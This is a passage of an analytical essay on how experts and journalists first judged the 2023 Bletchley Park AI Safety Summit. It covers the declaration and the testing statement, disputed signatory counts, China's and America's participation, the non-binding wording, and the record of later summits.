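# How experts and the press first judged the 2023 Bletchley Park AI Safety Summit

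## What was agreed at Bletchley Park and who commented on it

The AI Safety Summit of 1 and 2 November 2023 was the first meeting of governments devoted to the safety of artificial intelligence. The British government hosted it at Bletchley Park, the estate outside London where Alan Turing and others broke German ciphers in the Second World War. On the first day, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, published a joint text called the Bletchley Declaration. Commentators began to give their verdicts within hours. Some saw a diplomatic breakthrough, others a vague, non-binding text, and others a publicity event with the wrong guest list. They were often judging different documents, though they called them all "Bletchley".

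### Why the summit met, and who came

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced the summit on 7 June 2023 during a visit to Washington. In its press release, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, the UK government noted that dozens of experts had warned a week earlier that AI might endanger humanity much as pandemics or nuclear weapons do. It also promoted Britain, mentioning OpenAI's and Anthropic's new London offices and saying that leaving the European Union let the country act faster.

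The government deliberately kept the agenda narrow. Its public introduction to the event, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), named two kinds of risk: misuse, such as a model helping someone carry out a biological or cyber attack, and loss of control over advanced systems that do not act as people intend. The government left misinformation, discrimination and mass automation to other forums, such as the OECD and the Council of Europe, and to each country's own policymaking.

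Both risks were thought to arise mainly from "frontier AI". The term covered general-purpose models that match or exceed the best models of the day, and included narrower systems only if they had dangerous abilities. *Frontier AI capabilities and risks*, a government discussion paper, explained that in practice this meant mainly the large language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard. Nicole Wheeler, who works on AI and biosecurity at the University of Birmingham, was concerned that the definition has no fixed threshold. Wheeler pointed out in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the UK AI Safety Summit* that the frontier moves, so restrictions on a capable model might lapse as soon as somebody builds a better one.

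The government had planned for about 100 participants, but about 150 took part. Its list of confirmed attendees, also titled *AI Safety Summit* (2023) and dated 31 October, has 27 foreign governments, 46 universities, charities and research bodies, 40 companies and industry groups, and seven international organisations. Those who came included Kamala Harris, the US vice president, Ursula von der Leyen for the European Commission, Sam Altman of OpenAI, and Elon Musk. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) noted that the French president and the German chancellor stayed away, and reported complaints that campaign groups had too few seats.

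### The declaration, and how many countries agreed to it

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) is about 1,300 words long. Its opening paragraphs cover AI in general, including its promise for health, education and the climate, and the need to deal with bias, privacy and human rights in systems already used in housing, employment and justice. It first mentions frontier AI in the fourth paragraph, where the governments acknowledged that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", intentionally or not. They were most worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and they also feared that frontier systems would amplify disinformation. They said developers had a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety and encouraged them to be open about how they measure and contain dangerous capabilities.

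The governments set themselves an agenda of building a shared scientific understanding of AI's risks and developing policies to match those risks, each country in its own way. They also resolved to support an international research network and looked forward to meeting again in 2024. The text is not legally binding and carries no penalty.

The 28 countries were Australia, Brazil, Canada, Chile, China, France, Germany, India, Indonesia, Ireland, Israel, Italy, Japan, Kenya, the Netherlands, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, Switzerland, Türkiye, Ukraine, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. They are usually called "signatories", including by ministers, but the published text has no signatures and ends with a list of the countries "represented".

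Press accounts nevertheless give the number of signatories as 27, 28 or 29, mostly for clerical reasons. The official list has 29 names because it includes the European Union, placed alphabetically between China and France as if it were a country. James and Suleiman's same-day Reuters report, *28 countries and the EU sign the "Bletchley Declaration" on AI* (2023), correctly counts the EU separately. Pinsent Masons' *Global powers sign Bletchley declaration on AI safety* correctly gives 29 signatories, but the New Zealand Science Media Centre's *AI Safety Summit in the UK* (2023) wrongly gives "29 countries". SiliconANGLE's *28 countries sign Bletchley Declaration on AI safety* (2023) counts the United States, Britain, China and 25 others, and leaves out the EU. The British government added to the confusion with its own press release, *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of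 frontier AI* (2023), which refers first to 28 countries "including the US, EU and China", then to 28 countries "as well as the EU", and then quotes Sunak on "more than 25".

The figure of twenty-seven countries is harder to trace. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at Southampton, and Trisha Ray of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, wrote a week later of officials from twenty-seven countries in *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (Hall and Ray, 2023). The figure probably comes from the attendee list of 31 October, which leaves out the host. That list is a poor guide to which countries backed the declaration, because it includes New Zealand, which joined only in October 2024, and omits Chile, which joined at the start.

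### The testing statement

On the second day a smaller group met and agreed on a separate statement about testing, which the government issued as *Safety Testing* (2023). Ten countries (Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States) and the European Union support it. China, India and every African, Latin American and Middle Eastern country that had backed the declaration the day before are not listed. The companies listed are Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI.

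It covers who should check new models for dangerous abilities, and when. Developers remain responsible for devising and running safety tests. The governments recognised an "increasing role" in making sure that outsiders also evaluate frontier models built in their countries, before and after release, for threats to national security, public safety and society. They planned to invest in public testing capacity, share results with other countries where a model will be used, and eventually work towards common standards.

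Sunak called this a "historic agreement" in the UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*, and said that until then only the companies had tested their own models. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) goes further, describing the parties as agreeing to "state-led testing" before release. The statement itself is weaker. Governments "plan" to act "depending on their circumstances", and no clause gives them a right to see a model or hold back its release. Taylor Wessing correctly described it as non-binding. Even so, pre-deployment testing was more specific than anything in the declaration, and people who commented on the first day had not yet seen it.

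### Two institutes, a report and more summits

The British and American governments each made a national decision to create an AI safety institute and timed it to coincide with the summit. Sunak had announced the British institute the week before, and the government launched it on 2 November to prepare tests for the models due the following year. Harris announced the American one on 1 November. According to the White House's *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023), it would be part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency, and would test for dangerous capabilities and write guidance on discrimination and on labelling AI-generated content. Harris also reported that 31 countries had joined an American declaration on military uses of AI, which is separate from the summit's declaration and which China has not joined.

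The scientific report, by contrast, did come out of the summit. The countries present agreed to support a review of research on frontier AI's capabilities and risks, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner. The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report* (2023) limited the review to summarising existing work, with no new material and no policy recommendations. The list of supporting countries has 30 names because it includes Mexico, which is not on the declaration's list. A later UK government account of the report also gives the figure as "30 nations", so four different country counts are in circulation.

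Finally, participants agreed to meet again. South Korea would co-host a small virtual summit within six months, and France would host a full one a year later. The Chair's Summary also lists eight bolder topics that participants discussed but put off to those meetings. Several participants suggested that voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal footing. One proposed that developers should, in certain circumstances, have to prove a model safe before releasing it, and another that governments should test models early in training. Participants agreed to none of this at Bletchley, but they did discuss some of what critics found missing.

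### The American yardstick

Two days before the summit opened, President Biden signed an executive order on AI, and many commentators judged the summit against it. The order used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over private industry. According to the White House's *President Biden Issues Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), any company developing a model that poses a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health would have to notify the federal government when training it. The company would also have to share the results of its red-team tests, in which people try to make the model misbehave.

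The order also covered privacy, workplace surveillance, and discrimination by landlords and benefits programmes. Critics could therefore contrast it with the summit on two grounds, that the summit produced no binding rules and that it neglected present harms. Robert Trager, who directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, made the first comparison in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the Bletchley Declaration*, judging the declaration "somewhat behind" the order. The comparison is limited because a president has the power to impose duties on American companies, which a joint text of 28 governments lacks. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, as Bloomberg Government's *Biden's Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset* (2025) reported.

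### The reactions in order of date

The earliest criticism came weeks before the summit. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* covered objections made after the government published its introduction to the summit in late September. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies the social effects of AI and data, argued before the summit that a definition based on extreme risks would leave all existing systems outside international governance. The first of the Science Media Centre's two collections of comments also predates the summit, so its contributors were forecasting. For example, Alina Patelli of Aston University expected a "bare-bones regulatory document" and praised the limit of 100 participants. These comments are good evidence about the plan but not about the results.

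On 1 November commentators had little to judge beyond the declaration and news of the two institutes. Shortly after noon, New York time, David Meyer of *Fortune* published *The Bletchley Declaration is no game changer* (Meyer, 2023), but he called the declaration a solid start. On the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people who worry about catastrophic AI risk write, a commenter under *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety* was pleased with the list of countries and hoped for later agreements "with teeth". The 17 contributors to the Science Media Centre's second collection were all reacting to the declaration alone. Trager's complaint that the countries had agreed on principles without a roadmap is a fair reading of the declaration, but it predates the testing statement and so is not a judgment on it.

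The communiqué, the joint statement by civil society participants, belongs with the day-one reactions. Although its heading includes "Post-Summit", it is dated 1 November, and its signatories wrote it before the summit's second day.

The main summit documents were out by the evening of 2 November. Greg Clark, who chaired the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, commented as the summit closed. The committee's *Bletchley Park AI summit SITC Chair comment* (2023) calls for near-term problems to be treated as urgently as frontier risks. The University of Oxford (2023) published its experts' views on 3 November. Some of them had clearly read the summit documents, including Ana Valdivia of the Oxford Internet Institute, who worked from the official summaries of the first day's eight roundtables.

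Hall and Ray's article and Scimex's *Australia signs international AI declaration*, an Australian collection of comments, appeared the following week. The government also reported to Parliament that week, on 9 November, in the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023). King's College London published *King's researchers comment on the outcomes of the UK AI Safety Summit* (2023) on 23 November. In it, the computer scientist Peta Masters worried that the leading developers stand to gain from mystifying everyone else. Later comments may disagree with earlier ones only because their writers had more to read.

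### Who was asked, and who was in the room

Much of this material comes from press offices. The Science Media Centre, a British charity that supplies journalists with expert comment, publishes the replies it gets from the people it approaches, and universities do the same with their own staff. The contributors were not sampled to represent the field, and almost all of the 17 on day one worked at British universities, companies or professional bodies. A majority among them for or against the declaration would therefore be very weak evidence of what AI researchers in general thought. The collections do record the arguments informed people were making on a given day, in their own words.

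Some comments also appeared in more than one place, so counting articles would count some experts twice. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who runs a programme on AI risk at Cambridge, welcomed the declaration as an important step forward. His comment appears in identical form in Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration*, and in the Science Media Centre's collection. Also in that collection, Elena Simperl of King's College London criticised the emphasis on frontier models, and City A.M.'s *'Doom mongering' Bletchley Declaration slammed by tech experts for lack of scope* reprinted the remark.

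Some commentators had connections to the summit or its participants. The Ada Lovelace Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Oxford all sent delegates. Will Cavendish, who welcomed the declaration's optimism in the day-one collection, had advised both DeepMind and the British government. Hall sat on the United Nations' new advisory body on AI, whose work overlapped with the summit's. The government's closing press release quoted praise from the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, whose companies were party to the testing statement. These connections do not make the comments wrong, and a delegate may well know more than an outsider, but such connections are hard to check. Five of the 17 day-one contributors did not answer the Science Media Centre's request to declare their interests, nor did six of the eight in the earlier collection. The attendee list names organisations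 but no individuals, and a fuller list was still to come in January 2024, according to the UK Parliament's *AI Safety Summit* (2024).

Most of the discussions were closed to reporters. The official record of the first day's roundtables is the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), a set of summaries prepared with the chair of each table. Outsiders who wrote about the discussions relied on the host government's account or on what delegates chose to tell them.

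## Was it a breakthrough to get the United States and China to sign one text?

Much of the early praise for the summit was about China. In *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks*, Hall and Ray observed that headlines had focused on the "remarkable feat" of getting China, the European Union and the United States to sign one declaration despite agreeing on very little else. Getting all three to sign was an achievement, but a smaller one than some admirers described, because China agreed to the declaration but not to the testing statement. It also had more precedents than the British government suggested.

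### The case for a breakthrough

In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) called the declaration the first international statement on the nature of AI's risks and stressed that every country present had backed it. Some people had said that Britain should not invite China, and others that it could never get China's agreement, but Sunak told the audience that "both were wrong."

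The declaration proved the second group wrong, but it could not settle the first group's doubt that China would keep its word. Michael Kratsios, who had been Donald Trump's chief technology officer and was then at the data company Scale AI, raised this doubt at the summit. The Washington Post's *Global Adversaries and Allies Reach First Agreement on Containing AI Risks* (2023) quotes him as "extremely disappointed" to see the Chinese government there and reports that he thought it a huge mistake to expect Beijing to do what it promised.

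Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre who attended the first day, took the opposite view in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*. Martin was realistic about Chinese surveillance, but argued that no set of rules could be global without Beijing and that excluding China would not slow its AI development. Martin has the stronger argument on the declaration, because trust matters most when one side gives something up in return for a promise, and nobody at Bletchley gave up much.

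The state of US-China relations made the joint text look more impressive. The Post described the summit as a rare meeting of senior American and Chinese officials. Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, shared the stage with Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister in China's science and technology ministry, and both gave speeches. According to Reuters' *China, US and EU agree to work together on artificial intelligence safety* (2023), Wu offered Beijing's help in building an international "governance framework". Raimondo called for global solutions but added that "we will compete as nations".

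Even journalists who were cool about the summit tended to concede that bringing the United States and China together was an achievement. Bloomberg News' *Rishi Sunak Finds US Reluctant to Give Ground on AI Safety* (2023) is mostly about the limits of British influence, but it calls the joint appearance of American, British, European and Chinese representatives a "diplomatic coup". GZERO Media (2023) reported that experts found Sunak's success with China "particularly laudable", but considered the text a statement of intent. One person quoted in the New Statesman thought it "incredible" to have got the three powers into a room at all. Kinnard (2023) was less impressed in the Associated Press's *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance*, counting the 28 signatures among the summit's "arguably modest achievements".

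The opening sentence of Chinese state broadcaster CGTN's *UK summit reaches Bletchley Declaration, calling for responsible AI development* (2023) closely follows the UK government's press release, including the phrase "world-first agreement". This is weak evidence of what Chinese experts thought, but it suggests that the Chinese government was happy for audiences at home and abroad to hear the declaration described in the British government's terms. In Germany, Table.Media's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) led instead with the testing deal, which did not include China.

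Academics gave a more practical reason for valuing China's presence. In the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts comment on the outcomes* (2023), the philosopher John Tasioulas suggested that China's presence was perhaps the summit's biggest achievement, since meaningful global regulation of AI is impossible without China. But he also thought the declaration's value might be "largely symbolic". These views can both be right if China's participation mattered more than the text. Xiaolan Fu, who studies technology and development, also singled out China's presence. Trager credited Britain with creating a continuing forum for broad engagement instead of another version of the G7, the group of seven rich democracies.

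*The Spectator* published two opposed verdicts within a day, but they judge different things, and a reader could accept almost all of both. The Spectator Australia's *Sunak's Bletchley Park gamble pays off* (2023) bases its favourable verdict mainly on China. It describes agreement between Washington and Beijing as "no mean feat" and reports that one minister compared the talks to East-West arms negotiations in the Cold War. The Spectator Australia's *Sunak's AI summit has achieved little on its own* (2023) does not mention China. It complains that Washington was not following Britain's lead and that nobody can enforce a voluntary testing deal.

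### What China agreed to

Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, made the boldest version of the claim. Cuéllar (2023) credited British officials with "a major diplomatic breakthrough" in *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy*. The article appeared on 9 November, a week after the summit, when all the main documents were public.

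Cuéllar's main evidence was a joint commitment by 28 governments and leading AI companies to test advanced models for safety before release. Cuéllar wrote that Britain had persuaded China, Brazil, India and Indonesia to sign it, as well as the EU and the United States.

This is wrong. The UK government lists all four countries under the declaration, but none of them as supporters of the testing statement. Cuéllar appears to have combined the declaration's long list of countries with the testing statement's more specific commitment. The declaration mentions testing only as part of the responsibility of companies that build frontier AI and as a subject for each country's future policies, so signing it did not commit any government to test anything before release.

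Cuéllar's other evidence is stronger, but only some of it concerns China. The two AI safety institutes did not need China's agreement. China did support the scientific report led by Bengio, which Cuéllar considered "even more" important than the institutes and the testing commitment. Matt Clifford, the technology investor who was Sunak's representative for the summit, confirmed China's support to MPs on 8 November in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). Each country would nominate experts, which Clifford thought important because all 28 could take part on equal terms.

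Cuéllar was also judging work that Carnegie had contributed to, as the article discloses. Carnegie staff had worked with the British government on parts of the summit. They had argued for an international panel of experts, helped sketch out an AI institute, and made the case for testing models before release, all of which Cuéllar praised as results. Carnegie also had a seat in the final closed session with Sunak and Harris. This involvement does not explain the mistake, which somebody with that much access might have been expected to avoid, but it is a reason to give the word "breakthrough" less weight than if an outsider had used it.

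Sunak was more careful on this point in his speech than Cuéllar was in his article. He attributed the declaration to every nation present and the testing deal to "like-minded governments" and companies.

Clifford told MPs that China did not sign the testing statement because the organisers had always meant to hold the session on testing without it, and that there had been no disagreement. One reason he gave was that Chinese AI companies did not serve customers abroad and Western ones did not serve customers in China, so the two groups of governments had different companies to deal with. The other was that the tests would be intrusive and touch on national security, where Britain and China do not cooperate. He added that China's rules for its own AI companies were already much stricter than anything in the West, partly because of censorship.

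The first reason is weaker now because people outside China widely use Chinese models. Many of these models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them. *The Bletchley Park artificial intelligence summit*, published at the time by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, suggested that the testing statement could have more substance than the declaration, but asked what the testing statement would do about China and Chinese companies.

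The two-track arrangement also confused reporters. Kinnard wrote that China did not attend the second day. Hall and Ray reported that Wu was at closed government meetings that day, though nobody acknowledged this publicly at the time. According to Clifford, Sunak chaired a session for like-minded countries while Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, chaired another for ministers from all 28 countries, in which China took a full part. Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, had said beforehand that it "might not be appropriate" for China to join some sessions. Meyer described this as including China but keeping it at a distance.

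By signing, China backed the declaration's warning of catastrophic harm and the scientific review. This was worth having because, according to Clifford, even the definition of frontier AI had been contentious beforehand. But he acknowledged that the organisers "had to keep the declaration relatively high-level". The Post's reporters noted that the governments issued the declaration at the start of the summit rather than the end, which suggested that officials had already agreed as much as they could before it began.

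### Had it happened before?

The Lowy Institute's writer argued that agreement of this kind was "hardly new". In November 2021, all 193 members of UNESCO, the United Nations' agency for education, science and culture, had adopted a *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*. The writer thought the declaration made no advance on that text or on the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

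Neither the UNESCO text nor the OECD's principles are a precedent for agreement between the United States and China. The United States left UNESCO at the end of 2018 and did not return until July 2023, so it was not among the 193 member states that adopted the UNESCO text. The United States is a member of the OECD, but China is not.

Other examples support the objection better. In June 2019 the G20, which includes both countries, endorsed a set of AI principles drawn from the OECD's. They were non-binding, like the declaration, and covered fairness, transparency, accountability and safety. In February 2023, at a conference in The Hague, the United States and China both backed a call for the responsible military use of AI. Clifford reminded MPs that a G20 communiqué had already included a line on AI, a few sentences before he described the declaration as a first for the two countries.

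Sim went further in the *South China Morning Post* article *AI deal shows China and US can work together on tech regulation*, calling the declaration the first international agreement both countries had signed since one on fishing in the central Arctic Ocean in 2018. This is incorrect because they signed a trade deal in January 2020. The comparison also overstates the declaration's status, since the Arctic agreement is a treaty and Clifford told MPs that the declaration is not.

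The Bletchley declaration's subject was new. The G20's principles were about AI in general, and the text from The Hague was about its military use. Neither dealt with the possibility that the most advanced general-purpose models might cause a catastrophe or escape human control. Sunak's claim to the first international statement on the nature of these risks is therefore much easier to defend than the press release's "world-first agreement", which is open to the Lowy Institute's objection.

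### Did Washington upstage its host?

Other critics thought the Americans had spoiled the occasion. Biden's executive order and the American AI safety institute both came within a week of Sunak's promise to set up the world's first such institute. On the summit's first day, Harris gave a speech at the US embassy in London, about 50 miles away. *The Spectator* quoted her as saying that "it is America that can catalyse global action and build global consensus".

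Keegan McBride, another of the Oxford experts, concluded that the summit had failed to make Britain the leader in AI safety. He thought the attempt had been undercut by the executive order and by the G7's Hiroshima process, which had just produced a code of conduct for AI developers. Anand Menon, who directs the think tank UK in a Changing Europe, told Bloomberg that the US "definitely cut across the summit" and that its timing was "insensitive". ITPro's *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides* goes further in its headline, and Axios' *The post-UK AI summit world* (2023) contrasts the leaders' talk of moving in unison with the competing measures they were announcing.

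British officials denied that there was a problem. One told Bloomberg that Washington had mentioned its plans for an institute months earlier and had meant to announce them at the summit. Clifford called the US "our closest partner on this". When a reporter asked whether the executive order had stolen the summit's thunder, Sunak replied "I think actually the opposite", in a Politico story reposted by the Tech Oversight Project (2024). These denials show that the Americans did not surprise their hosts, but the Americans may still have competed with Sunak for attention. Bloomberg reported that Harris spoke away from the conference to get more press coverage, and that her team was pleased with the result.

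Martin wrote that a more optimistic country would have taken the American announcements as proof that a smaller power had forced a superpower to act. *The Spectator*'s favourable article similarly argued that the US was copying the British institute. Deadlines make governments finish things, and the American institute may well owe something to the summit. The case is weaker for the executive order. The *New Statesman* pointed out that Washington was already moving towards more regulation, "summit or no summit", and cited American work with the EU and the US declaration on military AI that February.

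The charge concerns Britain's standing, not the agreement between the US and China. Matthew Gill of the Institute for Government, a British think tank, judged the two separately in *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off*. Gill credited Sunak with starting a conversation among governments about AI's risks and withstanding the controversy over China. But Gill thought that other countries had "humoured" Britain's hopes of leadership as much as embraced them, that Britain's influence might already have peaked, and that it had little chance of leading a regime that included both the United States and China. The *New Statesman* imagined a humbler role for Britain as the next Geneva or Reykjavik, a place where larger powers come to negotiate.

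### Who has signed since

Later summits tested whether Bletchley had started a habit. The two powers have both signed a summit's main joint text only once more.

| Summit | Text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | The declaration | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Ministerial statement | Signed | Did not sign |
| Paris, February 2025 | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | Refused | Signed |
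| New Delhi, February 2026 | Summit declaration | Signed | Signed |

Clifford had expected China to take part in Seoul, and it did send a representative. But China did not sign the ministers' statement, which 27 countries and the EU signed. That statement was more specific than the Bletchley text. The ministers agreed to work on thresholds at which a model's risks would become severe, for example if it could help someone make chemical or biological weapons.

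In 2023 commentators had treated China as the difficult signatory. At the Paris summit fifteen months later, about 60 countries backed the final statement, including China and India, while the United States and Britain refused. The Independent's *UK and US have refused to sign 'inclusive' AI declaration at summit* reported that JD Vance, the US vice president, warned other countries there against AI deals with "authoritarian regimes". The British refusal surprised people more. Queen Mary University of London's *The UK in the AI regulation debate* notes that many saw it as a U-turn by a Labour government that had planned to regulate AI, and that press reports linked it to Britain's wish to avoid American tariffs.

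More than 80 countries, including the United States, China and Britain, endorsed the New Delhi declaration. It was again general and voluntary. Kratsios, who had been disappointed to see China at Bletchley, led the American delegation.

The two governments also began to deal with each other directly on AI. Richard Ghiasy of the Leiden Asia Centre had called the declaration "very significant" in Sim's article and predicted that AI would be "low-hanging fruit" for the coming meeting between Biden and Xi Jinping. Two weeks after Bletchley, Biden and Xi agreed to hold government talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva in May 2024. That year each country also backed a resolution on AI that the other had proposed at the United Nations. In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. This agreement was narrower than anything in the declaration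 but much more concrete, and they reached it without a 28-country summit.

This record supports the modest verdicts of 2023 better than the grand ones. Tasioulas and Trager were right that China's presence mattered, and the summits have continued with both the United States and China attending. But the two countries have signed the same document most readily when it required little of them, and Bletchley did not commit either to signing the next one. A change of president in Washington influenced who signed in Paris more than anything the governments had agreed in 2023.

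## Was the text too vague, and did it matter that it bound nobody?

Rival governments could sign the declaration because it required almost nothing of them. Critics complained about this on the day, and the wording supports their complaint. It is less clear whether a stricter text would have done more good. The summit's most lasting results, a scientific report and the British AI safety institute, did not need a treaty. The AI companies' promises about safety were voluntary too, and companies have kept them unevenly.

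### What the governments promised

The strongest verb in the declaration, as published by the UK government, is "resolve". The governments used it four times and never used "commit". They resolved to work together on safe AI, strengthen their cooperation on frontier risks, support a network of researchers and keep talking. Most of the other verbs, such as "affirm", "recognise", "note" and "welcome", express opinions rather than promises to act.

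The promise closest to regulation is to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on the risks of frontier AI. The words "as appropriate" let each government decide whether to do anything. The governments used that phrase or "where appropriate" five times, and twice added that policies might depend on "national circumstances". They set no budget or deadline for acting, and appointed nobody to check what they did.

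The governments asked even less of companies. No company signed the declaration, and the governments only "encourage" openness about dangerous capabilities. A developer could publish nothing without breaking the declaration. A government could also pass no laws without breaking it, as long as it kept cooperating in some form.

The governments had more specific proposals available to them. Around the time of the summit, a group of Chinese and Western scientists, including Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao, issued a joint statement, which Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reproduced in *On the UK Summit* (2023). The scientists wanted governments to require registration of models above a certain level of capability, independent audits of frontier developers, and the immediate shutdown of any system that crossed agreed red lines. However, scientists do not have to carry out what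 they recommend, so their statement is poor evidence that 28 governments could have agreed to the same terms.

### How many experts complained

A writer for the Lowy Institute dismissed the declaration as "commonplace platitudes". The 17 experts who replied to the Science Media Centre on 1 November were politer, but six of them complained that the text lacked detail or legal force.

Four of the six wanted more detail on who would do what, and how. Anthony Cohn of the University of Leeds found the declaration "heavy on vision, but, unsurprisingly, light on detail". Marc de Kamps of Leeds, Nello Cristianini of Bath and Jonathan Aitken of Sheffield made similar points. Only Rogoyski and Trager objected that the text was not binding.

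The count of six critics depends on some judgement calls. Aldo Faisal of Imperial College London called the declaration "very sensible" but thought the real work of designing regulation was only beginning, and Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that the test would be cooperation on concrete steps. Counting them would make eight, but both were describing what should come next rather than criticising the text. Three others (Stuart Armstrong, Hamed Haddadi and Heba Sailem) did not assess the declaration, so six out of 14 is a fairer proportion than six out of 17. Stephanie Baxter of the Institution of Engineering and Technology praised the declaration as "comprehensive".

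Not all six wanted stricter rules, either. De Kamps thought that the government was right not to put any research off limits and that nobody could enforce a moratorium on risky AI. Cohn welcomed the declaration as a first step.

Only three of the 17 mentioned China, although it dominated the headlines. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Elena Simperl were glad that China had signed, while Rogoyski only found its support for open-source AI interesting. The sample is small, but academics who read the text closely seem to have been more interested in its contents than in who had signed it.

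### Trager's two comments

Trager changed his tone within two days but kept his main criticism. On 1 November he took the verb "encourage" as confirmation that governments were continuing with voluntary regulation, which he considered "very likely to be insufficient". By 3 November, in the University of Oxford's *Expert comment*, he was crediting Britain with "real leadership" and "concrete outcomes to show for it".

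Most of the outcomes he named were outside the declaration. They included the two AI safety institutes and Bengio's report, which he thought could play the role for AI that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) plays for the climate, provided it worked faster. He thought the most important achievement was probably the agreement that AI poses security risks alongside other risks to society.

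Trager named as a specific achievement of the second day the recognition that somebody should monitor the development of AI as well as its deployment. This reading is generous, because the testing statement does not cover tests during training. Participants put that idea off to later summits, according to the UK government's Chair's Summary.

Trager still found no agreement on a path to international standards and oversight, or on who should build one. He had made the same complaint on 1 November, when he said a roadmap was missing. He did not withdraw his remark about voluntary regulation, and he had little reason to after the second day, since the testing statement was also voluntary.

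He took the same line before the Seoul summit in *Goals for the Second AI Safety Summit*, a paper he wrote with five other researchers for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. Garfinkel, Anderljung and colleagues judged Bletchley "largely a success" but pointed out that the declaration "only briefly elaborates" on its goals and contains little about how future summits would pursue them.

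### What safety researchers thought

People who worry about catastrophic AI risk had the most reason to want a strong text, but many were pleased because they had not expected much.

Lennart Heim of GovAI judged the summit against outcomes that he and Garfinkel had said it might produce, some months beforehand, in *What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish?*. His review, which Mowshowitz reproduced in *On the UK Summit*, covered six of these outcomes. Heim counted five as achieved and left open whether Britain's own AI policies would spread. He was also glad that China had come. But the goals were easy to meet. For example, almost any joint text would have met the goal that governments produce shared commitments and consensus statements, which Heim marked as achieved with the words "We got the Bletchley Declaration."

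Heim also counted the safety policies that leading AI companies published just before the summit. Ó hÉigeartaigh had helped check the policies of six companies against 42 good practices recommended by the British government. In the University of Cambridge's *The AI Summit was a promising start*, he reported that none of the six followed all of them. No company had prepared responses to worst-case scenarios or let outsiders examine its training data. Ó hÉigeartaigh concluded that "we cannot rely on voluntary self-regulation" and wanted regulators to be able to intervene at every stage of development, as they do with new medicines.

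Ó hÉigeartaigh's earlier comment, on the website of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, contains a good reason why binding rules would have been hard to write in 2023. He called the testing of AI models a "nascent area" and said it was exceptionally difficult to guarantee the safety of systems that can take many kinds of action in open-ended settings. A law requiring developers to pass a safety test would have needed a reliable test.

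Mowshowitz went through the declaration paragraph by paragraph and bluntly criticized much of it. He called the opening "highly unobjectionable" and asked whether it had any actual content, and he described the section on developers' responsibilities as generic talk. But he thought the text was about as good as could reasonably be expected, and wrote that six months earlier he would have been "thrilled" to hear that governments would get this far. He declared the summit a success mainly because two more would follow.

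According to Mowshowitz, the campaign group ControlAI objected that the declaration did not mention extinction and that Sunak, who had spoken plainly about extinction before, left it out of his closing speech. ControlAI was right about the declaration, which mentions "catastrophic" harm and problems of control but not extinction. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all warned of extinction in a public statement that May, and the joint statement by Chinese and Western scientists also warned of an existential risk.

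Naming extinction would have made the warning clearer without obliging anyone to act on it. *Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023), a ControlAI paper from the month before the summit, made the more important argument that voluntary commitments by companies were an "inappropriate and insufficient" response to the risk of extinction. It proposed a multinational consortium to oversee advanced AI and a global cap on the computing power used to train it. The declaration would have fallen short of those proposals however it described the danger.

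Connor Leahy, who runs the AI safety company Conjecture, was much warmer than ControlAI, even though he was known for his alarm about AI and Andrea Miotti listed both organisations as affiliations. Perrigo (2023), in *U.K.'s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress*, reported for TIME that Leahy thought Britain had done "something really phenomenal". Leahy was praising the seniority of the guests and the quality of the discussions, while ControlAI was judging what governments had written down.

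PauseAI, whose members protested outside the gates, wanted a halt to training models more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. It welcomed pre-deployment testing but argued that governments would eventually have to regulate before training begins. A check before release comes too late if a model is dangerous while its developer is still training it or using it internally. Mustafa Suleyman, whose company Inflection AI supported the testing statement, told reporters that he opposed a pause for now but that the industry might have to consider one within about five years.

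### The argument that a first meeting lays groundwork

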